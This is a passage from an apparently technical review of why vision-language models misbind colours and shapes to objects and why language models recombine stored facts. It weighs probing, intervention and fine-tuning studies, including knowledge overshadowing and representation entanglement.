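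−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The binding information is then about 0.53 bits, so an observer who is right nine times out of ten has only about half the information, because guessing alone would be right half the time.

In this example both scenes have the same feature code, but usually the features vary too. A representation can then reduce uncertainty about the objects just by showing which colours and shapes are present. The researchers subtract that part:

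binding information beyond features = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Here I(O; Z) is the binding information defined above, and I(F; Z) is the same measure for features.

To apply this to real networks, the researchers trained a probe to predict the object code from Z and used its errors to estimate the remaining uncertainty. An imperfect probe overestimates this uncertainty, so the method tends to underestimate the binding information. They tested the vision encoder DINOv2-Large on images of 18 coloured shapes, for which H(O) was 39.9 bits. The encoder produces a vector for each patch and a *summary token*, which is a single vector for the whole image.

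| What the probe reads | Share of binding information found | Share found beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, deep network as probe | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors, attention probe | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The patch vectors preserve almost all of the pairing information, but more than half of it is missing from the summary token, where 18 objects share one vector. This fits the idea that shared space causes interference. But vision-language models usually pass the patch vectors to the language model, not just a summary, so many of their binding errors on simple scenes probably arise after the encoder. The two probes of the summary token also give different results, which shows that a simple probe can miss a pairing encoded in a more complicated form.

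Results may differ in cluttered scenes. In images of three-dimensional objects, the share of binding information beyond features fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as a lower camera angle hid more of each object. That test used the summary token and an average of the patch vectors, so it does not show how much of this information the individual patches lost. Like other probes, the measure also cannot show whether a model uses the information.

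### Places in the image as tags

Assouel and colleagues looked for the point at which a model loses or misuses the pairing. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, and had it describe the remaining one. At the end of the caption, activations in the middle layers mainly reflected the remaining object's location, and those in later layers reflected its colour and shape. The model thus seems to find a location first and then look up what is there, using the location as a tag much like the binding IDs in text.

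To test this, the researchers estimated the average difference between the attention keys at two locations and used it to swap the tags of two objects. When they then asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of locations. The swap worked best in layers 21 to 28, where they had found attention heads that fetch an object's features.

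The tags were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. The researchers therefore took images with many shared features and replaced the model's layer 18 activations at the end of the caption with the average from images that had more varied objects and in which the missing object was in the same place.

| Arrangement of objects | Accuracy, varied features | Accuracy, shared features | Shared features, activations replaced |
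|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that weak location tags cause some of the errors. But the model still made many of the errors even though the replacement in effect supplied the missing object's location. Some errors must therefore arise later, when the model retrieves the colour and shape.

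The experiment does not explain why shared features weaken the tags. One possibility is that the model has to match each phrase in the caption to an object before it can tell which object is missing. "Red square" is easy to match if nothing else in the image is red or square, but harder if the image also contains a red circle and a blue square. Assouel and colleagues did find an earlier stage, around layers 5 to 15, in which the model uses an object's features to look up its location.

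Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced the source of the location signal. In five models from three families, most of it came from the vision encoder, and the language model added a weaker signal. Probes could read the encoder's signal from nearby patches of background as well as from the objects themselves. When the researchers strengthened this signal across whole photographs, they corrected up to 55% of the answers that models had got wrong. The questions were about objects' relative positions, so the result supports the importance of location signals but does not show that strengthening them would fix swapped colours.

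### Handling objects one at a time

If interference causes the errors, objects that share a feature with the target should compete for the model's attention. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* tested this on images containing one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors had the target's colour, a third had its shape and a third had neither. Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed most of its attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

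Interference would produce this pattern, but a successful search might produce a similar one, since a person looking for a green T also does well to check the green letters first. The measurements are averages over images, so they do not show that the model attended more to these distractors when it made an error.

The researchers then trained two copies of the model, one to answer immediately and the other to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour, one object at a time, before answering. After training, both copies found a single target almost perfectly. When the images contained several targets, which should make the task easier, only the copy that listed the objects remained accurate. It also paid much less attention to distractors.

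This supports the prediction that direct training would teach a model to answer correctly without teaching it to bind in a general way. In a second task, the training images contained at most 10 objects, and the copy that answered immediately fell to 0% accuracy on images with 11 to 15. This result is weaker evidence, because that copy had never learned to give a number above 10, while the other could keep adding objects to its list.

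Models did worse when they wrote dots in place of coordinates, so writing more text was not enough. They also did worse when they gave the coordinates after describing the object. They did best when they located an object first and then named its features, which is the same order as in the mechanism Assouel and colleagues describe. But the researchers had to train the model on artificial examples of pointing for each task. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was very poor at counting by pointing.

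### Objects of the same kind in photographs

In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 524 photographs, each showing three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars. A typical question asks for the colour of the leftmost car. The researchers recorded whether each wrong answer matched another object in the group.

These errors made up 5.8% of all answers from Gemini-3.5-Flash and 34.0% of those from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table also gives results for a subset of 4,261 questions, where the researchers cropped the photograph around the object each question asked about.

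| Model | Swaps, all questions | Answers that fit no object in the group | Swaps in subset, full photograph | Swaps in subset, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.0% | 7.9% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.6% | 6.9% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0% | 7.4% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7% | 7.1% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
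| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 9.3% | 7.5% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 5.8% | 9.7% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping removes most or all of the other objects, so a wrong answer that still matches one of them is more likely to be a misread colour than a binding error. The crops kept a margin that could include part of a neighbour, and the researchers had to reword the questions. Even so, judging by the last two columns, interference from other objects appears to cause about half of the swaps in the two weakest models and few or none in the strongest. The overall swap rates therefore overstate how often these models make binding errors.

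Xu and colleagues also report that about 81% of the swaps gave the attribute of an object right next to the correct one. Most groups had only three objects, so a model that picked one of the other objects at random would often pick a neighbour. It would do so two-thirds of the time in a group of three and half the time in a group of four, or about 60% of the time across the whole collection. Neighbours do seem to interfere more than distant objects, but much of the 81% would be expected by chance.

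Asking the models to list all the objects and their colours before answering reduced InternVL3-8B's swaps from 14.0% to 9.7% but lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 54% to 32%. LLaVA, the older model, may not follow the longer instructions well enough to benefit from handling the objects one at a time.

### Training on answers that are nearly right

Another possible remedy is to train models on *hard negatives*, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. For a question about the colour of a handle, a hard negative might be the colour of another object in the picture. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* tested this method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B.

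The training mainly taught the models about spatial relations. On an independent set of questions about where objects were, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 85.9%. LLaVA-1.5 (57.6% to 60.8%) and Idefics2 (63.8% to 69.8%) improved much less. Most of the improvement depended on spatial questions in the training data.

The results showed little sign of a general improvement in binding. On new questions of the types used in training, only LLaVA-NeXT improved significantly, mainly on spatial and counting questions. LLaVA-1.5 answered 73.3% of colour questions correctly before training and 72.4% afterwards. The training also made it more likely to answer that absent objects were present.

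These results only partly test the prediction that such training would make models generalise less well. Training LLaVA-NeXT only on questions with the answer "left" or "right" raised its accuracy on questions about "above" and "below" from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. The model had therefore learned more than a fixed set of answers. But "left" and "above" are relations between objects, and improving on them may not require any change in how a model codes colours and shapes.

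### How far the comparison with people holds

Models resemble people most clearly in making more errors as the number of objects grows, if finding the target requires combining features. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,250 people on the same images as their models. Across 18 types of display, the models' error rates had a correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates and 0.91 with the time people took. The same displays are therefore hard for both people and models, but not necessarily for the same reason, since similar shapes on a crowded background would be difficult for almost any visual system.

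The effect of similarity is clearer in models than in people. Shared features make models worse at describing scenes and weaken their location tags, whereas experiments on people have given conflicting results about whether similar objects produce more illusory conjunctions. People also make these errors when the objects share no features. For example, a person shown a red T and a green O can see a green T. The shared-code view can explain this error because the network uses the same code for green whichever letter is green, but it needs a further assumption to explain why errors become more common when several objects are green.

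The best parallel for serial attention is the patient R.M., who made far fewer binding errors when he saw items one after another. GPT-4v improved when each pair of objects had its own image, and training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point to objects in turn improved its performance on new displays. Cropping helped some models but not the strongest ones, which may have had little interference left to remove.

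Wick looked for signs of serial search in the number of tokens that models write while reasoning. GPT-5.5 wrote more tokens as the number of letters grew, but only when the target combined two features, just as people take longer in such searches. People in the comparison data needed 9.2 milliseconds per extra item when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent, whereas GPT-5.5 used about five extra tokens per item when the target was present and three when it was absent. If GPT-5.5 checked every item before answering "no", we would expect the larger increase when the target was absent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote only about five tokens per display and was right 98% of the time, so a model can solve the task without any visible step-by-step search.

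The experiments on people and models also differ. Healthy people make illusory conjunctions mainly when a display appears briefly or their attention is elsewhere. A model has no such limit, since the image stays available while it writes. Campbell and colleagues compare a model's single pass through its layers to a person's quick glance, but no experiment has shown that the two impose the same limit. A model might also lose fine detail when it divides an image into patches. This loss seems unlikely to matter for the newest models on simple displays, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found Wick's targets after heavy blurring.

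A model's bias toward certain answers can also look like a visual error. When LLaVA-1.5-7B judged statements about spatial relations, it answered "true" 74% of the time with one order of the answer options and 98.5% of the time with the other, although only about half of the statements were true. People have response biases too, but psychologists can ask them what they saw and how sure they are, whereas it is much less clear what a model's answers to those questions would mean.

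Finally, models learn from their training data which colours things usually have. When the hard-negative study replaced the pictures with a plain grey image, Idefics2-8B still answered more than half of the colour questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. If a photograph shows a green banana next to a yellow lemon and a model says that the banana is yellow, the answer is a swap, but the model may have relied on the usual colour of bananas and never used the lemon's colour. Coloured letters avoid this problem because they have no usual colour.

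## Rival explanations of recombined stored facts

When a model gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Paris instead of Warsaw, it produces a recombined fact. Researchers explain such errors in three main ways. A frequent fact may displace a rarer one, the model may fail to retrieve or select the right attribute, or training on one person may change what the model stores about another.

### How a model recalls a stored fact

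Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. For example, it had to complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. At the last token of the subject's name, the early MLP layers add information about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens that best match the vector there are related to the subject.
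2. Information about the relation, in this case ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to fetch the right attribute from the subject's position.

The evidence comes from switching off parts of the model. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 removed about 88% of the related tokens at the subject's position, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

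In the third step, the model selects among attributes. In GPT-2, the right answer was the top token of at least one attention layer for 68% of the prompts. In these cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the model was not just copying the subject's most prominent attribute.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B makes this choice. They found that several components vote separately and the model adds up the votes. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the votes come from four sources:

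- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- *Relation heads* attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both and tend to favour the right answer.
- MLP layers at the last token also raise the scores of many countries.

Italy wins because it gets votes for both the subject and the relation. No single source has to find the answer alone.

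The subject heads often add votes for attributes that the question did not ask about. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball". This does little harm, since basketball is not a country and gets no votes from the relation heads. The risk is greater when the unwanted attribute is the right type of answer. This example uses invented scores for Marie Curie's birthplace:

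| | Warsaw | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the subject | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Votes for the relation | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability among the three | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Paris gets the highest score because it is strongly connected with Curie and is a plausible birthplace for anyone. Neither set of contributions represents the fact that Curie was born in Warsaw. A mixed head that added 1.5 only to Warsaw's score would correct the answer.

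This shows how adding votes could produce a recombined fact, but not how often it does. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, and Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. The sum also explains a wrong city from another part of Curie's life better than it explains another person's birthplace, which it would produce only if the subject heads had picked up information about that person or the relation heads favoured that city.

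### Later changes to this account

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers matter most for recalling facts in GPT-style models, but found that Qwen models rely more on attention.

The relation also seems to matter earlier than the three steps suggest. *Beyond Importance* (2026) replaced the output of one component with its output from another prompt and measured how much the model's answer changed. For the first MLP layer, the effect was 0.214 when the other prompt had a different subject and relation, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. This layer therefore mainly carries information about the relation. A later attention layer showed the opposite pattern, as we would expect if it retrieves information about the subject.

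Finally, the votes are less independent than a simple sum implies. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on the year. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject, and the heads most sensitive to the relation helped the model get the right answer. The relation therefore adds its own votes and also helps determine which facts about the subject reach the last token. If this selection fails, a model could make an error that a better choice of heads would have prevented.

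### Frequent facts displace rarer ones

Zhang and colleagues call the displacement of a rarer fact by a frequent one *knowledge overshadowing*. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues define it for a question with two conditions, A and B. Condition A overshadows B if the model's answer y depends almost entirely on A:

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

For example, when asked for outstanding male nurses, the OLMo model included a woman in its list. In OLMo's training data, which is public, female nurses appeared about 22 times as often as male ones.

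Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this idea into something they could measure. They consider two sets of statements that share some wording but have different answers. The *popularity ratio* compares the number of statements in the frequent set, m, with the number in the rare set, n:

P = m / n

The *length ratio* compares the whole question with the part that distinguishes it from the frequent ones:

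L = (length of shared wording + length of distinct wording) / length of distinct wording

The *relative hallucination rate* shows how often the model gives the frequent answer to the rare question, compared with how often it gives that answer when it is correct:

R = p(frequent answer | rare question) / p(frequent answer | frequent question)

In one example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, a politician. Only the word "singer" distinguishes this prompt from prompts about other famous North Koreans. The other six words are shared, so the length ratio is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. If the prompt said "singer and recording artist" instead, the distinct part would have four words and the ratio would fall to (6 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. On this account, the model would then be less likely to ignore those words.

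To test these effects, the researchers trained models on sequences of random tokens, with popularity and length ratios of up to 100. The relative hallucination rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each ratio and of the model's size, S:

R = α log(P / P₀)

R = β log(L / L₀)

R = γ log(S / S₀)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. In the first formula, raising the popularity ratio from 5 to 50 increases the rate as much as raising it from 10 to 100. These lines can hold only over a limited range, since they eventually give rates below zero or far above 100%. The researchers used the lines to predict hallucination rates in models they had fine-tuned on ordinary language, and the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate on average.

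### What "true statements only" means

Zhang and colleagues stress that these errors arise even when the training data contains no false statements. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model is repeating a mistake it has read. But the fine-tuning experiments used invented facts so that the models could not already know them. These statements were true only in the sense that nothing in the new training data contradicted them.

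In one task, the training data had five events with the location "Dubai" for every event with the location "Istanbul", and each came with the same question about where it happened. After training, models often placed the Istanbul events in Dubai. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 tests of such questions, Llama-2-7B had a relative hallucination rate of 51% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 74% at a ratio of 100 to 1.

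The answer joins a real event to a real location from another statement, so it counts as a recombined fact. But the model may have learned that the answer to this kind of question is usually Dubai, without confusing two events. A person who forgot where an event took place and guessed the most common location would make the same error.

A case from the 2025 paper looks more like a mix-up of two specific facts. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model who wrote a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, it named Kaplan, an author of a different paper on scaling laws. This is only one example, but it fits the account well because the two papers share a prominent phrase and Kaplan's is far better known.

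The strongest evidence that the rare fact survives comes from the researchers' method for correcting the errors. They hide one word of the question at a time and see whether the model's predictions change. If hiding a word makes little difference, the model is probably ignoring it. They then give that word more influence by subtracting the log-probability of each answer without the word, X′, from its log-probability with the full question, X:

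corrected score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

With this method, Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy rose from 41% to 65% on questions about the timing of events and from 21% to 47% on the random-token questions. The method adds no new facts, so in many cases the model must already have stored enough information to answer correctly.

### Popular answers in ordinary questions

For ordinary questions, the evidence that popularity causes errors is weaker. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, but we might expect about half to do so even if popularity had no effect. In only 20% to 40% of errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did.

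*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives stronger evidence against the explanation that models simply prefer the more famous person. It asked models to choose between two scientists and scored the scientists' fame by the length of their web pages, page views and external links. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

Neither result refutes overshadowing, because the theory concerns how often facts with similar wording appear, not how famous an answer is. A model could have learned enough about a famous scientist to avoid crediting them with other people's discoveries. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) states the theory in this narrower form, as a link between a dominant entity and some shared background that the model applies too widely. Testing it on ordinary questions would require counting competing statements with the same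 wording, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot do accurately for large collections of natural text.

### Whether larger models do worse

The claim that larger models overshadow more is the least convincing part of the theory. In the 2025 experiments, every model above 2.8 billion parameters came from a different family than the smaller Pythia models and had been trained differently before the experiment. In the fine-tuning runs, the researchers trained the smaller models on 16 examples at a time and the larger ones on one at a time. Any of these differences could affect how well a model learns a rare statement.

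Comparing models within one family avoids the first problem. The table gives the relative hallucination rates of the Pythia models in the 2024 tests on random tokens.

| Model size | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
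| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |

The popularity ratio has a large effect at every model size. Model size has no consistent effect, since the largest model had a higher rate than the smallest at the two lower ratios but a lower rate at the two higher ones.

The relative hallucination rate also counts only wrong answers that match the frequent one, so it does not measure overall error. A small model that answered the rare question with nonsense would have a low rate without being more accurate. A rate that rises with model size could therefore mean that larger models make different errors rather than more errors.

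Studies of real facts point the other way. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of them automatically. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which ranged from 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(a log₁₀ N + b log₁₀ T + c)

Here N is the number of parameters, T is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function with values between zero and one. Quality rose with both N and T, which together explained 60% of the variation. Larger models therefore recalled references better overall, but the score does not show whether they also recombined fewer of them, because it falls both when a model invents a title and when it gives a real title the wrong authors.

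### Missing knowledge or failed selection

Overshadowing describes which facts are at risk, but not where in the model recall goes wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for the faulty step in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, using models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They distinguish two faults that correspond to the first and third steps of recall:

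- In an *enrichment* error, the early MLP layers fail to supply the right attribute.
- In an *extraction* error, these layers supply the attribute, but the attention heads in the upper layers do not select it.

To tell them apart, the researchers converted the output of each MLP layer at the subject's last token directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of tokens in at least one layer, they classified the error as an extraction error.

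| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Pythia and GPT-J were about equally accurate but mostly made different kinds of errors. Accuracy alone therefore does not reveal which step failed.

To check the distinction, the researchers added random noise to the subject's name until the model preferred the right answer, then restored activations from the original run one at a time to see which brought the wrong answer back. The most important activations came from lower MLP layers for enrichment errors and from attention in the upper layers, just before the answer, for extraction errors.

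The extraction errors resemble what would happen if the model added up separate contributions to each possible answer. In these cases, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer (average score 1.69) than with the right one (1.17). Adding noise to the subject's name made the model prefer the right answer in 55% of attempts, compared with 14% for enrichment errors. If a subject head is adding to the wrong attribute's score, the noise could weaken that contribution.

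The 1% threshold is generous, though, because for Llama-2 the right answer only had to be among the top 320 tokens. The name of a town might raise the scores of many countries, including the right one, without the model knowing which country the town is in. A low rank also doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2 could give the right answer even when that answer ranked around 1,000th at the subject's position, although they measured the whole residual stream, not just the MLP output. The exact shares in the table are therefore less certain than the finding that errors arise in two different places.

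### Newer models know more than they recall

More recent studies suggest that failed recall has become the larger problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its tests, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Recall was worse for less popular facts and for some directions of questioning.

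Two other studies tried to get models to produce the missing answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the right answer and found that they could often complete the answer and recognise it as correct. This cue gives away part of the answer, so some of the successes could be guesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers that a model already gave occasionally. Recall improved although the training supplied no new facts.

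These results make it less likely that most errors in strong models come from missing knowledge. They are weaker evidence about recombination, because a model that fails to recall the right fact can also fabricate an answer or refuse. Failed selection and overshadowing could also both explain the same error. A model might output a frequent fact instead of the correct one because its attention heads select it, in which case overshadowing would describe the cause of the error and failed selection its location.

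### How learning about one person can change another

The third explanation attributes the errors to training. Wang and Sun argue that a network cannot easily update what it stores about one entity without also changing what it stores about others with overlapping activations, a problem they call *entanglement*.

Consider the last MLP layer that helps turn a name into a representation of a person. Suppose that a stands for Mary Stein and b for Mary Stone. Each representation is a weighted sum of the same vectors vᵢ:

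a = Σ αᵢvᵢ

b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

The weights αᵢ and βᵢ are the activations of the layer's hidden units for the two names. When the model trains on a fact, it changes the vectors vᵢ to reduce its error, or loss. Let gₐ and g_b be the gradients of the loss with respect to the two representations. Each vector contributes to both people, so its own gradient combines the two:

gradient for vᵢ = αᵢgₐ + βᵢg_b

With a learning rate of η, one training step changes each vector by −η times its gradient. Adding up the changes gives the movement of Mary Stein's representation:

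Δa = Σ αᵢ · (−η)(αᵢgₐ + βᵢg_b) = −η‖α‖²gₐ − η(α · β)g_b

The first term is the change that the model needs for facts about Stein. The second comes from facts about Stone, and its size depends on α · β, the overlap between the two sets of activations. If the training step concerns only Stone, then gₐ is zero, but Stein's representation still moves:

Δa = −η(α · β)g_b

Δb = −η‖β‖²g_b

For example, suppose the activations are (0, 1, 1) for Stein and (1, 1, 0) for Stone. Their overlap is 1, and ‖β‖² is 2, so Stein's representation moves half as far as Stone's, in the same direction. If the model is being trained on the fact that Stone was born in Leeds, this step could also make it more likely to name Leeds as Stein's birthplace.

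The derivation leaves out some parts of the network and treats the activations as fixed during the step. In a full model, training also changes the earlier layers that produce them. Wang and Sun expect the effect to build up across layers. The harm comes from updating shared structure, which they point out is often useful once training is over because similar concepts can then use the same features.

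### What experiments on reversed facts show

Wang and Sun tested this idea on the reversal curse, in which a model that learns a fact in one direction fails to recall it in the other. They first gave every person and relation its own vector, so the network did not have to recognise names. They trained it on both directions of some facts and one direction of others, then tested it on the missing directions.

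Ordinary transformers did well in this setting. Their mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the network's depth and the number of entities. A perfect score is 1. With 50,000 entities for learning the rule, all four depths scored about 0.95.

The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Ordinary transformers trained to predict the next token got 0.0% of the reversed facts right. The architecture can therefore learn reversal, but having to read and write names prevents it.

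Besides entanglement, Wang and Sun blame *inconsistency*, meaning that the network represents Mary Stone differently when she is the subject than when she is the answer. To reduce inconsistency, they used a design that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of its name. Networks with this design learned to reverse many facts, so the researchers could study entanglement separately.

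In the experiments, performance fell sharply as more entities shared each first name or surname, and some deeper networks dropped almost to zero when 20 entities shared each token. Widening the network helped only a little. Replacing the last layer of the part that recognises names with a *memory layer*, which gives different names almost separate storage, helped much more. The memory layer version had 61.4 million effective parameters, nearly the same as the widened version's 61.1 million, so extra capacity does not explain its advantage.

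This is good evidence that overlapping names interfere with learning to reverse facts in these networks. But memory layers did not help ordinary transformers that still had to predict names. Inconsistency therefore seems to be the main obstacle in ordinary models, and entanglement seems to limit performance only after designers have addressed the inconsistency.

The link to binding errors is more speculative. Wang and Sun measured whether the network ranked the right person highly, but not whether its wrong answers belonged to people with similar names. They conjecture that the reversal curse in large language models is a binding problem.

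Chughtai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of the reversal curse. In their account, training on "A is B" strengthens a path from A to B but not one from B to A. When asked about B, the model therefore lacks a path to the answer, but it has not mixed up any people.

A model that answers reversed questions correctly may still store a fact and its reverse separately, so success on these questions is a poor test of binding. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) studied models that largely overcame the reversal curse because their training hid different parts of each fact and made them predict the missing part. In these models' MLP layers, the representation of a fact was still far from that of its reverse, as if the models had stored them as two separate facts.

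The wording of the test matters too. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that exchanging the two names does not always produce a valid question. Curie was born in Warsaw, for example, but so were many other people. Wang and Sun avoided this problem by using only relations with a single right answer in each direction.

### New facts that damage old ones

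Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) test interference more directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they did not. They then tested the models on other facts they had known before fine-tuning but that were not in the fine-tuning data.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these other facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. The table shows final accuracy when the researchers trained different parts of the model.

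| Layers trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without new facts | – | 95.8% |

Training on familiar facts did little harm, so the damage came from learning new ones. Almost all of it still occurred when only the MLP layers could change, which fits the derivation for those layers. Training attention alone added almost no facts to a Qwen model, which is surprising given the evidence that Qwen relies more on attention for recall. Perhaps the layers a model uses to recall facts are not the ones in which fine-tuning most easily stores new facts.

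The researchers then tested whether the damage depended on the number of new facts or on their similarity to old ones. Some new facts were about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others about places with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning that Bergadena is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply with the number of such facts. Random identifiers caused almost no damage, even with a million new facts.

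A lack of storage space does not easily explain this result, since a million facts about random identifiers also take up space. The result also counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply teaches models to answer when they do not know, because both kinds of training did that. Overlap between new and old entities is the best explanation. It is further supported by a method that kept the model's predictions close to its earlier ones, which reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2, with less movement in the representations of the old entities.

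*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly made a model worse at recalling facts about people it had learned earlier. But neither study shows that the resulting errors were recombined facts. Kaplan and colleagues counted any wrong answer to a question the model had previously answered correctly. If interference works as the derivation suggests, models trained on Bergadena should wrongly place real cities in Greece more often than in other countries.

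Ordinary pretraining may also do less damage than fine-tuning, because old and new facts appear together and later examples can correct a representation that has moved. A rare fact gets few such corrections, so frequency is still part of the explanation.

### Two people with similar names

The accounts predict different errors for two people with similar names if only one is famous. Suppose Mary Stone is a famous novelist born in Leeds, and Mary Stein is an obscure botanist born in Cork.

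| Explanation | Likely wrong answer about Stein | Errors about Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent facts displace rarer ones | Leeds | Rare |
| Missing knowledge | A common birthplace, such as London | Rare |
| Failed selection | A place connected with another part of Stein's life | Possible, with places from Stone's own life |
| Entanglement | Leeds | More likely after recent training on Stein |

Overshadowing and entanglement both predict that the model will often answer "Leeds", so this answer alone would not distinguish between them. They differ on what should reduce the error. The question "Mary Stein was born in" has one distinct word and four shared ones, so its length ratio is 5. Changing it to "Mary Stein the botanist was born in" lowers the ratio to about 2.3, so overshadowing predicts fewer errors. Entanglement makes no clear prediction about the longer question, because it attributes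 the error to damage already done in training.

Changing the order of training is another way to test these explanations. Overshadowing depends on the number of statements about each person, regardless of which came last. Under entanglement, training on Stein after Stone could damage facts about Stone, the famous novelist, unless training also continued on facts about Stone.

The two explanations could also reinforce each other. Suppose that the model trains on Stone P times as often as on Stein, and that all the gradients are the same size. From the formula for Δa, the push on Stein's representation from facts about Stone, relative to the push from her own facts, is:

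P × (α · β) / ‖α‖²

If the overlap is a tenth of ‖α‖² and Stone appears 50 times as often, facts about Stone push Stein's representation five times as hard as her own facts do. This estimate is too high, because gradients shrink once the model has learned a fact, but a small overlap could still matter when one person is much more famous.

Model size might also help distinguish the explanations. Zhang and colleagues' law predicts more displacement in larger models. Smith and colleagues' theory of recall assumes that representations overlap less in larger models, which would reduce interference. Their results fit that assumption but do not test it directly, and Wang and Sun found that extra width helped only slightly.

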